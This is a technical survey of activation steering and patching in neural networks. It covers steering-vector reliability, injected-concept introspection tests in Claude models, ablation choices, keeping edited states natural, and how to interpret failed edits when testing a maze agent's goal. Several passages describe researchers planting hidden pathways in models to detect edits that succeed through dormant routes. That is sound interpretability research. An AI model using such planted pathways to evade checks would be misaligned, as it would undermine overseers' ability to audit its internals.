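Some steering vectors may be unreliable because no single direction represents the behavior well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. For each set, it averaged the activation differences between paired examples to get a steering vector, then compared that vector with each pair's difference. Vectors worked more reliably when the pairs' differences pointed in similar directions.

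If one pair of examples gives the difference (1, 0.1) and another gives (1, −0.1), the average is (1, 0), which is close to both. If the pairs instead give (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), the average is (0.1, 0), which is a tenth as long and nearly perpendicular to both. A researcher who raises the strength to 10 to compensate gets the same vector as in the first case, (1, 0), but now neither pair of examples supports that direction.

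Braun also found that steering works better when the activations for the two answers form well-separated groups along the vector. A researcher can check both properties before steering, and if the result is poor, she has reason to doubt the vector before doubting that the model has the behavior.

Braun built vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompts, and they worked about equally well even though they pointed in clearly different directions. He concludes that vectors become unreliable when a straight line is too simple an approximation of how the model represents the behavior.

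### Asking a model whether it notices an edit

A language model can also answer questions about an edit. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. For instance, to inject the idea of capital letters, he added a steering vector computed from two prompts, one in capitals and one used as a control.

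At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, sometimes before writing anything that could have given the concept away. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked most often, while much stronger injections caused what Lindsey calls "brain damage". Here too, a missing report can mean either that the injection was too weak to notice or that the model could no longer answer sensibly.

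A model that reports an injected concept may be responding to how unusual its state is, not to the concept itself. Lindsey notes that the model's internal recognition might represent only that the thought was out of place. If the model names the concept correctly, that is evidence that it has access to more than the unusualness of its state.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeats the experiment in open models and separately counts answers that name the right concept, answers that name a wrong one, and answers that report an injection without identifying the concept. It covers 61,575 injections in a Qwen model, at 15 layers and five strengths, and 26,272 in a Llama model. In both models, answers became less coherent as the strength increased. Qwen detected injections at lower strengths than Llama did, so no single range of strengths suits every model.

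*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes several other replications. Vogel found that another Qwen model could detect injections. Lederman and Mahowald examined whether steered models report an anomaly because steering makes the text in their context look improbable. If so, a model could detect an edit without checking its activations for one.

Rivera and Africa showed that a small amount of extra training can greatly improve detection. Their best model detected up to 95.5 percent of injections and named 71.2 percent of concepts it hadn't seen in training, without raising false alarms. The low rates in untrained models may therefore mean only that the models don't normally use the injected information to answer this question, not that they can't access it.

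## Borrowed states, size limits and trained constraints

An edit can fail because of its strength or its direction, so the safest activation values are ones the network has produced itself. A researcher can get them by running the network on a real input in which the desired fact is true.

### Borrowing activations from a donor

For the maze agent, a suitable donor is the same maze with the cheese at B and the agent on the same square. Patching from a donor gives the state

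ĥ = (I − D) h_target + D h_source

Here h_source is the donor's state and h_target is the state she edits. I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix of zeros with a one on the diagonal for each activation to replace. If h_target is (1, 2, 3), h_source is (7, 8, 9) and D selects the first activation, the result is (7, 2, 3). Grant and colleagues give a general form that also covers distributed alignment search. It multiplies both states by an invertible matrix W before the swap and undoes this afterwards:

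ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D) W h_target + D W h_source]

If D selects every activation in the layer, ĥ is the donor's state, which is reachable because the donor is a real input. But the researcher could learn just as much about the maze agent by showing it a new picture. To learn which activations carry the cheese's location, the researcher has to copy only some of them, and the result may be a state that no input produces, as the disc example showed.

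Researchers often patch a language model by replacing the whole vector at a single token. The new vector is natural, but later layers also draw on the other tokens, which still encode the original text. To check whether such patches work through unusual activity in later layers, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, reran successful patches in four language models while keeping later neurons within the range they have on natural prompts with the same answer. For these whole-vector patches, the restriction never removed more support for the answer than a typical prompt provides. For mean-difference vectors and distributed alignment search, at most 0.8 percent of successes failed this check.

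This is reassuring, but the check misses most cases of one kind. In these models, Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, so that they would know exactly which edits depended on those pathways. When every neuron in a pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the check caught at most 2.6 percent of the cases.

A well-matched donor reduces the risk of conflict because it differs from the original input only in the fact being edited. Such a donor doesn't always exist. For example, no legal Othello game can supply the activations for a board with an empty central tile.

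### Noise, zeros and averages

Sometimes a researcher wants to remove a fact instead of replacing it. The easiest way is to set activations to zero or add random noise. But zero is an arbitrary value for a model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favors activations from other inputs because they occur naturally. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), using activations from other inputs, or averages, also removes less. These methods delete what varies between the chosen inputs and keep what the inputs share, such as general grammar.

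Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with donor prompts on the task where GPT-2 Small must choose between two names. They either added noise to the repeated name at the input or swapped it for the other name, which gives an ordinary sentence with the opposite answer. On 500 unaltered sentences, the components that copy a name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct one. After the swap, these components kept the same pattern with the names reversed. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

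Zhang and Nanda then restored the original values of the earlier components that signal which name to avoid. After a swap, this brought back 104 percent of the model's original preference for the right name, but after noise it brought back only 49 percent. So the noise had removed the information those components carried and also disturbed the components that use it.

The choice between noise and donor prompts can also change a study's conclusions. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the strongest effect was two to five times larger with noise than with donor prompts. They recommend donor prompts whenever suitable ones exist, though they don't claim that the larger effect is false.

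Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why replacing a component's activation can do more harm than removing its information should. The replacement deletes what the component encoded about the input, but it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. This can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the rest of the network and produce activations that never arose in training.

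To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant value that changes the model's predictions least. A constant contains no information about the current input, so the damage that remains is mostly due to deletion. They then compared this damage with that of other replacements on the same name task:

| Replacement for a component's output | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement (median) |
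|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Value from a random donor | 17.7% |
| Average value | 33.0% |
| Value from a matched donor with different names | 88.9% |

For a typical component, most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from spoofing. A random donor did more damage than the average, even though its values are natural and an average may not be. Its values describe one sentence while the rest of the network encodes another. The matched donor did far less damage, partly because it still carries useful information about the original sentence.

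However, in networks that classify small images, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. Units in such networks often output zero on natural inputs, so zero may be an ordinary value for them, as it was for the key-collecting agent. A researcher can check this by measuring how often the unedited network produces zeros at the chosen layer.

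### Capping a feature at its observed maximum

A researcher who steers with sparse autoencoder features can limit the size of the edit directly. She records the feature's largest value m over a large set of ordinary inputs and never sets it higher than m. The edit is

h′ = h + (c − z) d

where z is the feature's current value, c is the new one and d is the feature's direction. This leaves the part of the activations that the autoencoder can't reconstruct as it was, which avoids the reconstruction error that Grant and colleagues measured.

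The cap can prevent the edit from having any visible effect. In experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found that interesting results typically required values outside the observed range. The experiments usually used values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. Values around 100 times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

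A model can also stay coherent at values above the maximum. For 29 features from the same model, Anthropic found that steering factors between −5 and 5 had little effect on scores on a broad knowledge test. But a good score doesn't show that the steered model reaches its answers in the usual way.

The maximum also depends on which inputs the researcher recorded. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, took its maximums from a public database of features and, in a separate test, from its own data. It also tested a version that changes a feature only if its current value is below the target, so that an edit meant to strengthen a feature can't weaken it.

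Even a perfect cap controls only one value at a time, so it can allow an unnatural state in which each value is ordinary, as in the disc example.

### Keeping the length of the activation vector

Another approach limits the size of the whole state. Instead of adding a steering vector, the researcher turns the activation vector toward the steering direction and keeps its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write this as

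y = r (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

The original vector has length r, and s is the steering direction. The direction v is the part of the original vector perpendicular to s, rescaled to length one. The number γ sets how closely the edited vector points along s, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction).

Suppose the activations are (3, 4), which has length 5, and s is (1, 0). With γ = 0.8, the result is 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), which also has length 5. Adding a multiple of s to reach the same direction would give about (5.33, 4), which is a third longer.

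Some evidence supports rotating activations instead of stretching them. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven language models. Probes trained only on the direction of the activations did about as well as probes trained on the full activations, while probes trained only on their length did little better than chance.

At high strengths, however, keeping the vector's length fixed made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At γ = 0.7, letting the vector grow by 20 percent lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on the target behavior changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that when more of a fixed-length vector points along s, it can hold less other information. This could happen as in the example,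 where turning the vector shrank the other activation from 4 to 3, while adding left it at 4. They tried growth of at most 20 percent, so the best amount might be larger.

Keeping the length also doesn't make a state natural. Any direction is allowed, including directions in which no natural state lies.

### Adapting the strength to each input

In-Distribution Steering chooses the strength from the natural states themselves. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, describe the procedure for a language model:

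1. Collect activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behavior, and from prompts where it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v.
2. Find the main directions in which all these activations vary, and keep enough of them to cover 40 percent of the variance.
3. Within these directions, measure how far each desired example lies from the average desired example. The measure is Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the examples vary less.
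4. Set the limit ε so that 95 percent of the desired examples lie within it.
5. At each token, use the largest strength α for which the distance of h + αv is at most ε.

The last step only requires solving a quadratic equation. Suppose two activations vary equally, so that the allowed region is a circle, with radius 2 and center (5, 0). From h = (0, 0) with v = (1, 0), the steered state enters the circle at strength 3 and leaves it at strength 7, so the rule gives 7. If the center is at (5, 3) instead, the steered state never enters the circle, and the rule gives the strength that brings it closest, which is 5.

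Vogels and colleagues compared their method with steering at fixed strengths and with MERA, an earlier method that increases the strength until the activations reach a set level along v. They tested six models on open-ended questions about refusal, hallucination and short-sighted preferences, and the scores below are averages over the models. A positive score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and a negative score is the share of good answers that it spoiled.

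| Method | Refusal | Other two behaviors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 4.6 |
| MERA | −0.22 | 0.38 | 7.7 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.86 | 0.39 | 4.7 |

A fixed strength of 1 suited refusal but was too weak for the other two behaviors. MERA did well on those but often produced broken text on refusal. In-Distribution Steering matched the better method in each case, with only slightly higher perplexity than the fixed strengths. On tasks with single-token answers, it had the best average score in five of the six models.

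These results show that the rule balances effect and coherence well, but not that the steered states are natural. The rule does not check the directions that hold the other 60 percent of the variance. Including more of those directions made steering less effective in the models where Vogels and colleagues tested this, and they attribute the drop to the difficulty of measuring distances in many dimensions. The rule also pushes each state to the far edge of the region, where natural examples are rare.

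Some adaptive methods have a different purpose, which is to protect tokens that need no edit. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to decide how strongly to steer each token. If the classifier gives a value g between 0 and 1, the new state is (1 − g) times the original state plus g times the fully steered one. When g is close to 1, an unnatural edit still goes through almost unchanged.

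### Moving an edited state back toward natural ones

A researcher can correct the edited state afterward instead of limiting the edit beforehand. She collects natural states of the intended kind, such as those from mazes with real cheese at B, and replaces the edited state with the nearest point in a region defined by those natural states.

The region can be their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the examples. Or it can be a flat surface through their average μ along the main directions in which they vary. If the columns of Q are these directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, the corrected state is

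x_proj = μ + QQᵀ(x − μ)

Either correction can remove information that the network needs. Suppose that in mazes with cheese at B, one activation varies widely with the agent's position, while another is 0.9 or 1.1 depending on whether a side passage is open. If the researcher keeps only the first direction, the correction sets the second activation to its average in every maze, so the later layers no longer receive information about whether the passage is open. This is a realistic concern because Azizi and colleagues found that the directions that most affected their models' output had almost no overlap with the directions of greatest variation.

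The flat surface also has no edges, so if natural values along a main direction run from −1 to 1 and the edit sets this value to 15, the correction leaves it at 15. The convex hull limits size, but it includes averages that may not resemble any natural state. In the ReLU network, this made a correctly aimed edit appear to fail.

Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that closeness to natural states doesn't guarantee that an edit works through the model's own mechanism. They measured how far each successful edit lay from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states, then tested how well this distance identified the edits that had worked through a planted pathway. A score of 1 would mean perfect separation, and 0.5 would be no better than guessing. In a task where the model continues a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she", the score was between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models,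 which means the edits that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than those that didn't. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

### Training an edit to look natural

Distributed alignment search trains an edit to produce the right output, but this objective doesn't penalize unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a second objective, the counterfactual latent loss, which compares the edited state with a target, h_CL. For each edit, they work out which facts the edited state should encode, then compute h_CL by averaging natural states that encode exactly those facts. For the maze agent, h_CL could be the average state over pictures with the same walls, the agent on the same square and the cheese at B.

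The loss for an edited state ĥ is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖)

The first term is half the squared distance between the edited state and the target. The second subtracts half their cosine similarity, so the loss is lower when they point in similar directions. If the edited state ĥ is (3, 4) and the target h_CL is (4, 3), the squared distance is 2 and the cosine similarity is 24/25, so the loss is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. A perfect match gives the lowest possible loss, −0.5. Training minimizes εL_CL plus the usual loss for wrong outputs, where ε sets the weight given to realism.

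Grant and colleagues tried this on a language model with 7 billion weights, in an experiment that Wu and colleagues had published. With small values of ε, the edited states moved closer to natural ones and the edits stayed as accurate as before. Suitable targets were rare in the original data, so they had to generate a matching input for every edit.

A second version, also tested, applies the loss only to the directions that encode the chosen facts and doesn't use the network's output. The test network was small and classified artificial states into ten classes. Each state had two informative values and 16 values of random noise. The table compares edits trained only on output with edits trained only on the new loss. Accuracy is the share of edits that gave the intended class.

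| Training objective | Earth mover's distance from natural states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right output | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The edits became much more natural with no loss of accuracy. The training never rewarded a particular output, so it also did not favor edits that produce one through a dormant route. This makes the second version a good candidate for testing goals.

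In one experiment, Grant and colleagues trained edits on classes that lay close together and tested them on classes that lay further apart, and vice versa. Distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on new classes (R² = 0.73). The effect was modest, with accuracy falling by about 3.4 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in distance.

The loss needs natural examples of the intended situation, so it can't be used for an impossible board or maze. Its target is an average, which may itself be unnatural, and it penalizes harmless departures along with harmful ones. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller departure makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

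Liu and Chen tried to target hidden pathways more directly by penalizing unnatural activity in the layers after the edit. They planted pathways in GPT-2 Small and trained edits on the "he" or "she" task. Three kinds of planted pathway push single neurons outside their normal range. For these, 98.5 to 100 percent of successful edits depended mainly on a planted pathway when trained without the penalty, compared with 4.5 to 4.7 percent when trained with it. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent.

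The penalty worked because the edits could instead use the directions that the model itself uses for this task. When Liu and Chen barred the edits from those directions, some still succeeded, and 92 to 100 percent of those successes depended mainly on planted pathways despite the penalty. A researcher who edits the wrong part of a network could therefore still get a convincing false success, for example by training an edit on channels in the maze agent that have nothing to do with the cheese.

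## Edits that follow the learned shape of natural states

Natural states may lie along a curve, which neither a convex hull nor a flat surface follows, so several research groups have tried to learn the shape of the natural states and keep edited states on it.

### Why a straight edit can leave a ring

When a language model works out a day of the week, its activations form a ring with the days in order. Suppose this ring is a circle of radius 1 in two activations, with the days evenly spaced. Monday is at (1, 0), and Thursday, three-sevenths of the way around, is at (−0.90, 0.43). Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday moves the activations through the midpoint, (0.05, 0.22), which is well inside the ring, where the model encodes no day. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away, almost as far as neighboring days are from each other.

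The point halfway along the ring is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday. Both routes reach Thursday but differ before and after it. If the researcher goes too far, she reaches Friday along the ring but ends up outside the ring along the straight line. The interpretability company Goodfire notes that a straight edit works when the concept lies along a straight line.

The same thing happens in the maze agent's channel 55, where the value is about 0.6 at the cheese. Averaging the activations for cheese at A and cheese at B gives two peaks of about 0.3. Real cheese halfway between A and B would give one peak of about 0.6.

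### Following a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token of each question, at layer 28, and find the 64 main directions in which they vary.
2. Average the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per day.
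3. Fit a smooth curve through these points, as a closed loop for days and months and an open line for letters and ages.
4. Move along the curve from one answer to another in 50 steps, write each state into the model, and record the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.

The model's natural outputs form a curve too. When the answer is Friday, for example, most of the probability is on Friday and some of the rest is on Thursday and Saturday. To score an edit, the researchers find the point q on this output curve that is closest to the edited model's output p, and compute

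−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the result is zero if p and q are the same. If p splits its probability evenly between two days and q gives them 90 and 10 percent, the result is 0.11. A path's score is the total of these results along the whole path, and a lower score means more natural outputs.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
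| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight path's score was about 2.8 times as high on average. Probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight path. Near the straight path's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the straight edit replaced all 4,096 activations at the last token, while the curved edit changed them only along the 64 main directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own state. Some of the difference in results may come from how much each edit replaced.

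A second experiment avoids this problem by working backward. The researchers chose a path of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The resulting path was closer to the curve. For days, it scored 0.77, up from 0.42 for the straight line, on a scale where 1 means lying exactly on the curve. Scores also rose in the other three tasks, but those searches included a small penalty on changes in the length of the activation vector, which might itself favor a curved path. The search for days had no such penalty.

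The method also works on surfaces. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk through them. After fitting a surface to the activations, they could move the predicted position along either axis of the grid with little effect on its position along the other.

### Editing a belief about an average

A straight edit can change the intended fact correctly and still distort another one. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. Llama has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read off the whole predicted distribution.

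They started with activations for lists with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and moved them toward the activations for a mean of 700. When the straight edit had shifted the predicted mean to 500, the predictions were also much more spread out. Following a curve fitted through the average activations for several means kept the predictions' standard deviation much closer to 100.

A researcher who checked only the mean would have accepted both edits. For example, an even mixture of the two original distributions also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is about 224.

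However, real inputs can also give this model a wide spread. When the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions became more spread out and took about 300 numbers to settle. The fitted curve covers only settled predictions with a standard deviation of 100, so real inputs can produce states that are off the curve.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to change the mean and standard deviation together by adding the activation changes for each. The result did not match the activations for lists that had both the new mean and the new standard deviation. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, edits to separate tiles combine well. To change two facts that interact as the mean and standard deviation do, a researcher has to fit a surface that covers both.

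Another version steered with a family of linear probes, one for each mean. It kept the standard deviation steady only while the mean was between about 300 and 500. The experiments used only numerical lists, for which the researchers knew the right distribution in advance.

### Learning the shape without labels

To fit a curve like the one for days, a researcher must label every prompt with its answer and decide beforehand whether the answers form a loop or a line. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. The researchers train a small network, called an encoder, to turn each activation pattern into a point, so that the distance between two points matches how much the model's outputs differ. The encoder needs only a list of possible answers, such as the seven days. The edit then follows the shortest path by this distance. The researchers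 still used labeled averages to choose where each test path started and ended.

They compared the learned path with a straight path and a fitted curve on the same four tasks, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. The last two columns show the probability the model gave the target answer at the end of the path.

| Task | Score, straight path | Score, fitted curve | Score, learned path | Target probability, straight or fitted | Target probability, learned |
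|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

In this experiment, the straight path and the fitted curve both stayed within the same 64 directions, and their scores were almost equal. The result for days is weak evidence, because in most cases neither edit made the target the model's top answer. For months, both edits always made the target the top answer, and the curve still had no advantage. The large gap that Wurgaft and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on how much of the activation vector each edit replaced.

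The learned path reached the target more strongly in every task, but its outputs were more natural only for days and months. It also replaced all 4,096 activations. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders on just the 64 directions, none steered the model in the 22 tests. They had not yet tried a straight path that replaces all 4,096 activations, so the improvement might come from replacing more of the state rather than from the path's shape.

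For the days task, they also computed the exact effect of each activation change on the output instead of using the encoder's estimate. The resulting paths were nearly identical to those from the estimate, but each took about three minutes to compute instead of 30 seconds. They didn't repeat this check for letters or ages, where the learned path did worst.

The results for ages also show a weakness of the naturalness score. An edit that does nothing leaves the output natural and gets an almost perfect score. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the straight path and the fitted curve scored well on ages partly because they hardly changed the model's output. A naturalness score therefore means little without a measure of whether the edit reached its target.

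Goodfire has looked for such shapes automatically by processing the directions of sparse autoencoder features, but considers finding them only half of the problem.

### Denoising an edited state

Fitting a curve also requires a fact with known values. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, instead model ordinary activations in general. They train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on one billion activation vectors that a language model produced while reading web text.

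During training, they mix a real vector z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the real vector, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The diffusion model receives the mixture z_t and t, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the real vector to the noise. Moving the opposite way removes the noise. For example, if an activation is 2 and the noise is −4, the mixture at t = 0.5 is −1. The correct prediction is −4 − 2 = −6, and subtracting half of it from the mixture gives −1 + 3 = 2. In practice, different real vectors can lead to the same mixture, so the model can only predict an average direction, and it removes the noise in small steps.

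To correct an edit, the researchers do the following:

1. Add the steering vector as usual.
2. Rescale each activation so that its natural values have mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Mix the edited state evenly with noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in about 20 steps.
5. Undo the rescaling and let the language model continue.

Starting with more noise allows a larger correction but also erases more of the edit.

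Luo and colleagues tested this with 500 sparse autoencoder features, three personality traits and positive sentiment, all in Llama models. At the same level of fluency, corrected edits had a stronger effect on the intended behavior than uncorrected ones. When they steered toward an "evil" personality, the text was as fluent at strength 3 with the correction as at strength 2 without it. Even if the correction weakens the edits, that wouldn't explain the gain, because the uncorrected tests also included weaker edits.

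A corrected edit can make text fluent without clearly achieving the intended effect. When steered toward positive sentiment, the model continued a sentence about government plans with "1" followed by a long string of zeros. With the corrected edit, the continuation was an announcement of a new railway line, which is sensible but not clearly positive.

The diffusion model also captures natural states imperfectly. The researchers compared groups of vectors using Fréchet distance, which measures how much their averages and variation differ. For the larger Llama model, generated vectors had a distance of 5.93 from real ones, while two groups of real vectors had a distance of 2.60. Sparse autoencoder reconstructions did worse, at 6.91. The correction, which noises and denoises activations, loses some information even when they are unedited. It raised the language model's prediction loss by about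 0.05 on unedited activations, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder.

Larger diffusion models worked better. Luo and colleagues trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion weights and found that the training loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

where C is the amount of computation. Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the gap between the loss and its estimated minimum of 0.52. Steering improved along with the loss. This result averages over edits at least as long as a typical activation vector, where the correction helps most, so it says less about modest edits.

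*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same correction to models of protein sequences, using both mean-difference vectors and sparse autoencoder features.

### When the correction reverses the edit

The diffusion model has no information about which fact the researcher wants to change. Suppose that four activations all equal −1 when the cheese is at A and all equal 1 when it is at B, that both locations are equally common, and that denoising works perfectly. Starting from a state with cheese at A, the researcher edits some of the activations and then applies the correction with half noise. Because the noise is random, the result varies:

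| Edit | Chance that the corrected state has cheese at B |
|---|---|
| Set all four activations to 1 | 98% |
| Set one activation to 1 | 16% |
| Set one activation to 5.5 | 89% |

The corrected state depends on whether the sum of the four activations is positive or negative after the noise is added. All four always agree after the correction, so the conflict between codes is gone. But when an ordinary-sized edit changes only one activation, the other three usually outweigh it and the correction returns the cheese to A. An oversized edit to one activation usually outweighs the other three, and the correction turns it into a complete edit of ordinary size.

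This makes the approach worth trying on edits like the oversized one that Mini and colleagues made in channel 55. Luo and colleagues model each token's activations separately, so their correction can't detect a conflict between two tokens. A diffusion model trained on the maze agent's whole layer could learn which channels normally agree.

The diffusion model's training data would matter a great deal. If the model saw only activations from the agent's own training mazes, it would tend to move edited cheese back toward the top-right corner. To prevent this, the researcher would have to include activations from mazes with real cheese elsewhere. Similarly, a diffusion model trained on activations from legal Othello boards would tend to put a disc back on an empty central tile.

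A fitted surface can fail in the opposite way. A surface fitted through the states for cheese on each open square will also contain points for cheese inside the walls between those squares.

### How close these methods come to a test on an agent

None of these studies edits how an agent that chooses its own actions represents the state of the world. In the nearest case, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict video frames of a car trying to climb out of a valley. They fitted a curve through the average activations for different car positions, then moved the encoded position up the hill, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car climbing smoothly. Along the straight line, the car appeared blurred or in an ambiguous place and then jumped to its destination.

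The frames are the best evidence here. The researchers also report probabilities for the car's position, but these aren't an independent check because they are computed from the distance between the activations and points on the fitted curve. The edit can't reveal a goal, because the network predicts what the car will do but doesn't drive it.

In an agent with memory, an edit also has to keep working over later steps, a problem that doesn't arise for the maze agent, which has no memory. *Compact but Moving* (2026) studies this in recurrent world models, which carry an internal state from one prediction to the next. It treats as separate questions whether a few directions are enough to make an edit and whether the edit stays organized and effective as the model continues by itself.

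Most of the language model experiments also edit something close to the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues edited a late layer, after the model had largely computed which day to name. They list edits to intermediate facts as future work. The location of the cheese is an intermediate fact.

A curved path may add little to a complete move from A to B. A straight path can end at the same natural average, and a donor maze with real cheese at B supplies an actual state instead of an average. The curve is more useful for intermediate values, or when the researcher can't produce a suitable donor.

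Oozeer and colleagues learn the shape of natural states from the network's outputs, which would be risky in a test of an agent's goal. If two cheese locations led to the same next move, the encoder would represent them as nearly the same state, even though the agent's later moves might differ. The agent's moves would also help determine the edit, which would make them weaker evidence of the agent's goal.

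A researcher can't tell from natural-looking behavior whether an edit worked. If the agent walks smoothly to A after a correction, it may be ignoring the cheese encoded at B, or the correction may have moved the encoded cheese back to A. To tell which happened, the researcher has to examine the corrected activations, ideally by comparing them with activations from the same maze with real cheese at B.

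## Telling a broken representation from an absent goal

Suppose a researcher edits the maze agent's activations to encode cheese at B, and the agent doesn't go there. The agent might not seek cheese, but the result could also have other causes.

### What a failure can mean

- The agent has no such goal. It may head for the corner wherever the cheese is.
- The edited state is broken. The later layers can't process it, so a goal that normally guides the agent has no effect.
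- The edit changed only part of the code. The later layers work normally, but most of what they receive still puts the cheese at A.
- The agent lacks the skill. It seeks cheese in familiar places, but it can't find a route to B or doesn't respond to cheese that far from the corner.

The agent's destination can help separate these explanations. If the real cheese is in the top-right corner, an agent that goes there may be following the unedited representation or just heading for the corner. The researcher can separate the two by putting the real cheese in the top left and the edited cheese in the bottom right. Walking to the top left then suggests that the agent seeks cheese and that the edit was incomplete. Shuffling back and forth suggests damage. Walking to the top right is still ambiguous, because an agent that has lost track of the cheese may go there out of habit.

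### How much evidence a failure provides

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the alternatives matter. Suppose a cheese-seeking agent goes to B 90 percent of the time if the edited state is usable and 20 percent of the time if it is broken. An agent without the goal goes there 20 percent of the time anyway. If b is the probability that an edit breaks the state, a failure is

0.8 / (0.1(1 − b) + 0.8b)

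times as likely without the goal as with it. The same reasoning gives the ratio for a success.

| Share of edits that break the state | A failure favors "no goal" by | A success favors the goal by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Half | 1.8 to 1 | 2.75 to 1 |
| Nine in ten | 1.1 to 1 | 1.35 to 1 |

If a researcher starts out giving "no goal" a probability of 50 percent, she should raise it to 89 percent after a failure when edits never break the state. When nine in ten edits break the state, she should raise it only to 52 percent, so she learns almost nothing from the failure.

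A success keeps more of its value as evidence, but only if agents without the goal rarely go to B. If the researcher trained the edit until the agent walked to B, an agent without the goal might also go there 80 percent of the time, through a hidden pathway. A success would then favor the goal by only 1.1 to 1, even if the edit never produced a broken state.

Repeating the test in more mazes may not help much, because researchers usually make the same edit in every maze, and a flaw in the edit may affect them all. If the edit had an independent 50 percent chance of breaking the state in each maze, ten failures in a row would favor "no goal" by about 300 to 1. If there is instead a 50 percent chance that the edit breaks the state in every maze, the ratio can never exceed 2 to 1, however many mazes the researcher tries.

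She gains more by making a broken state less likely. Reducing its probability from one half to one tenth raises the ratio for a single failure from 1.8 to 4.7. Incomplete edits and missing skills weaken the evidence in the same way, so she needs to check for those too.

This kind of ratio is called a Bayes factor. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recommends specifying both hypotheses and their initial probabilities before looking at the results. Otherwise, a researcher who dislikes a failure can decide afterward that the edit must have broken something.

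### Checking the agent and the procedure

Each of the following controls addresses a different problem.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Show the agent the same world through its input | The agent lacks the skill |
| Write the unedited state back with the same procedure | The procedure itself causes damage |
| Make a random edit of equal size | Any edit of this size would have the same effect |
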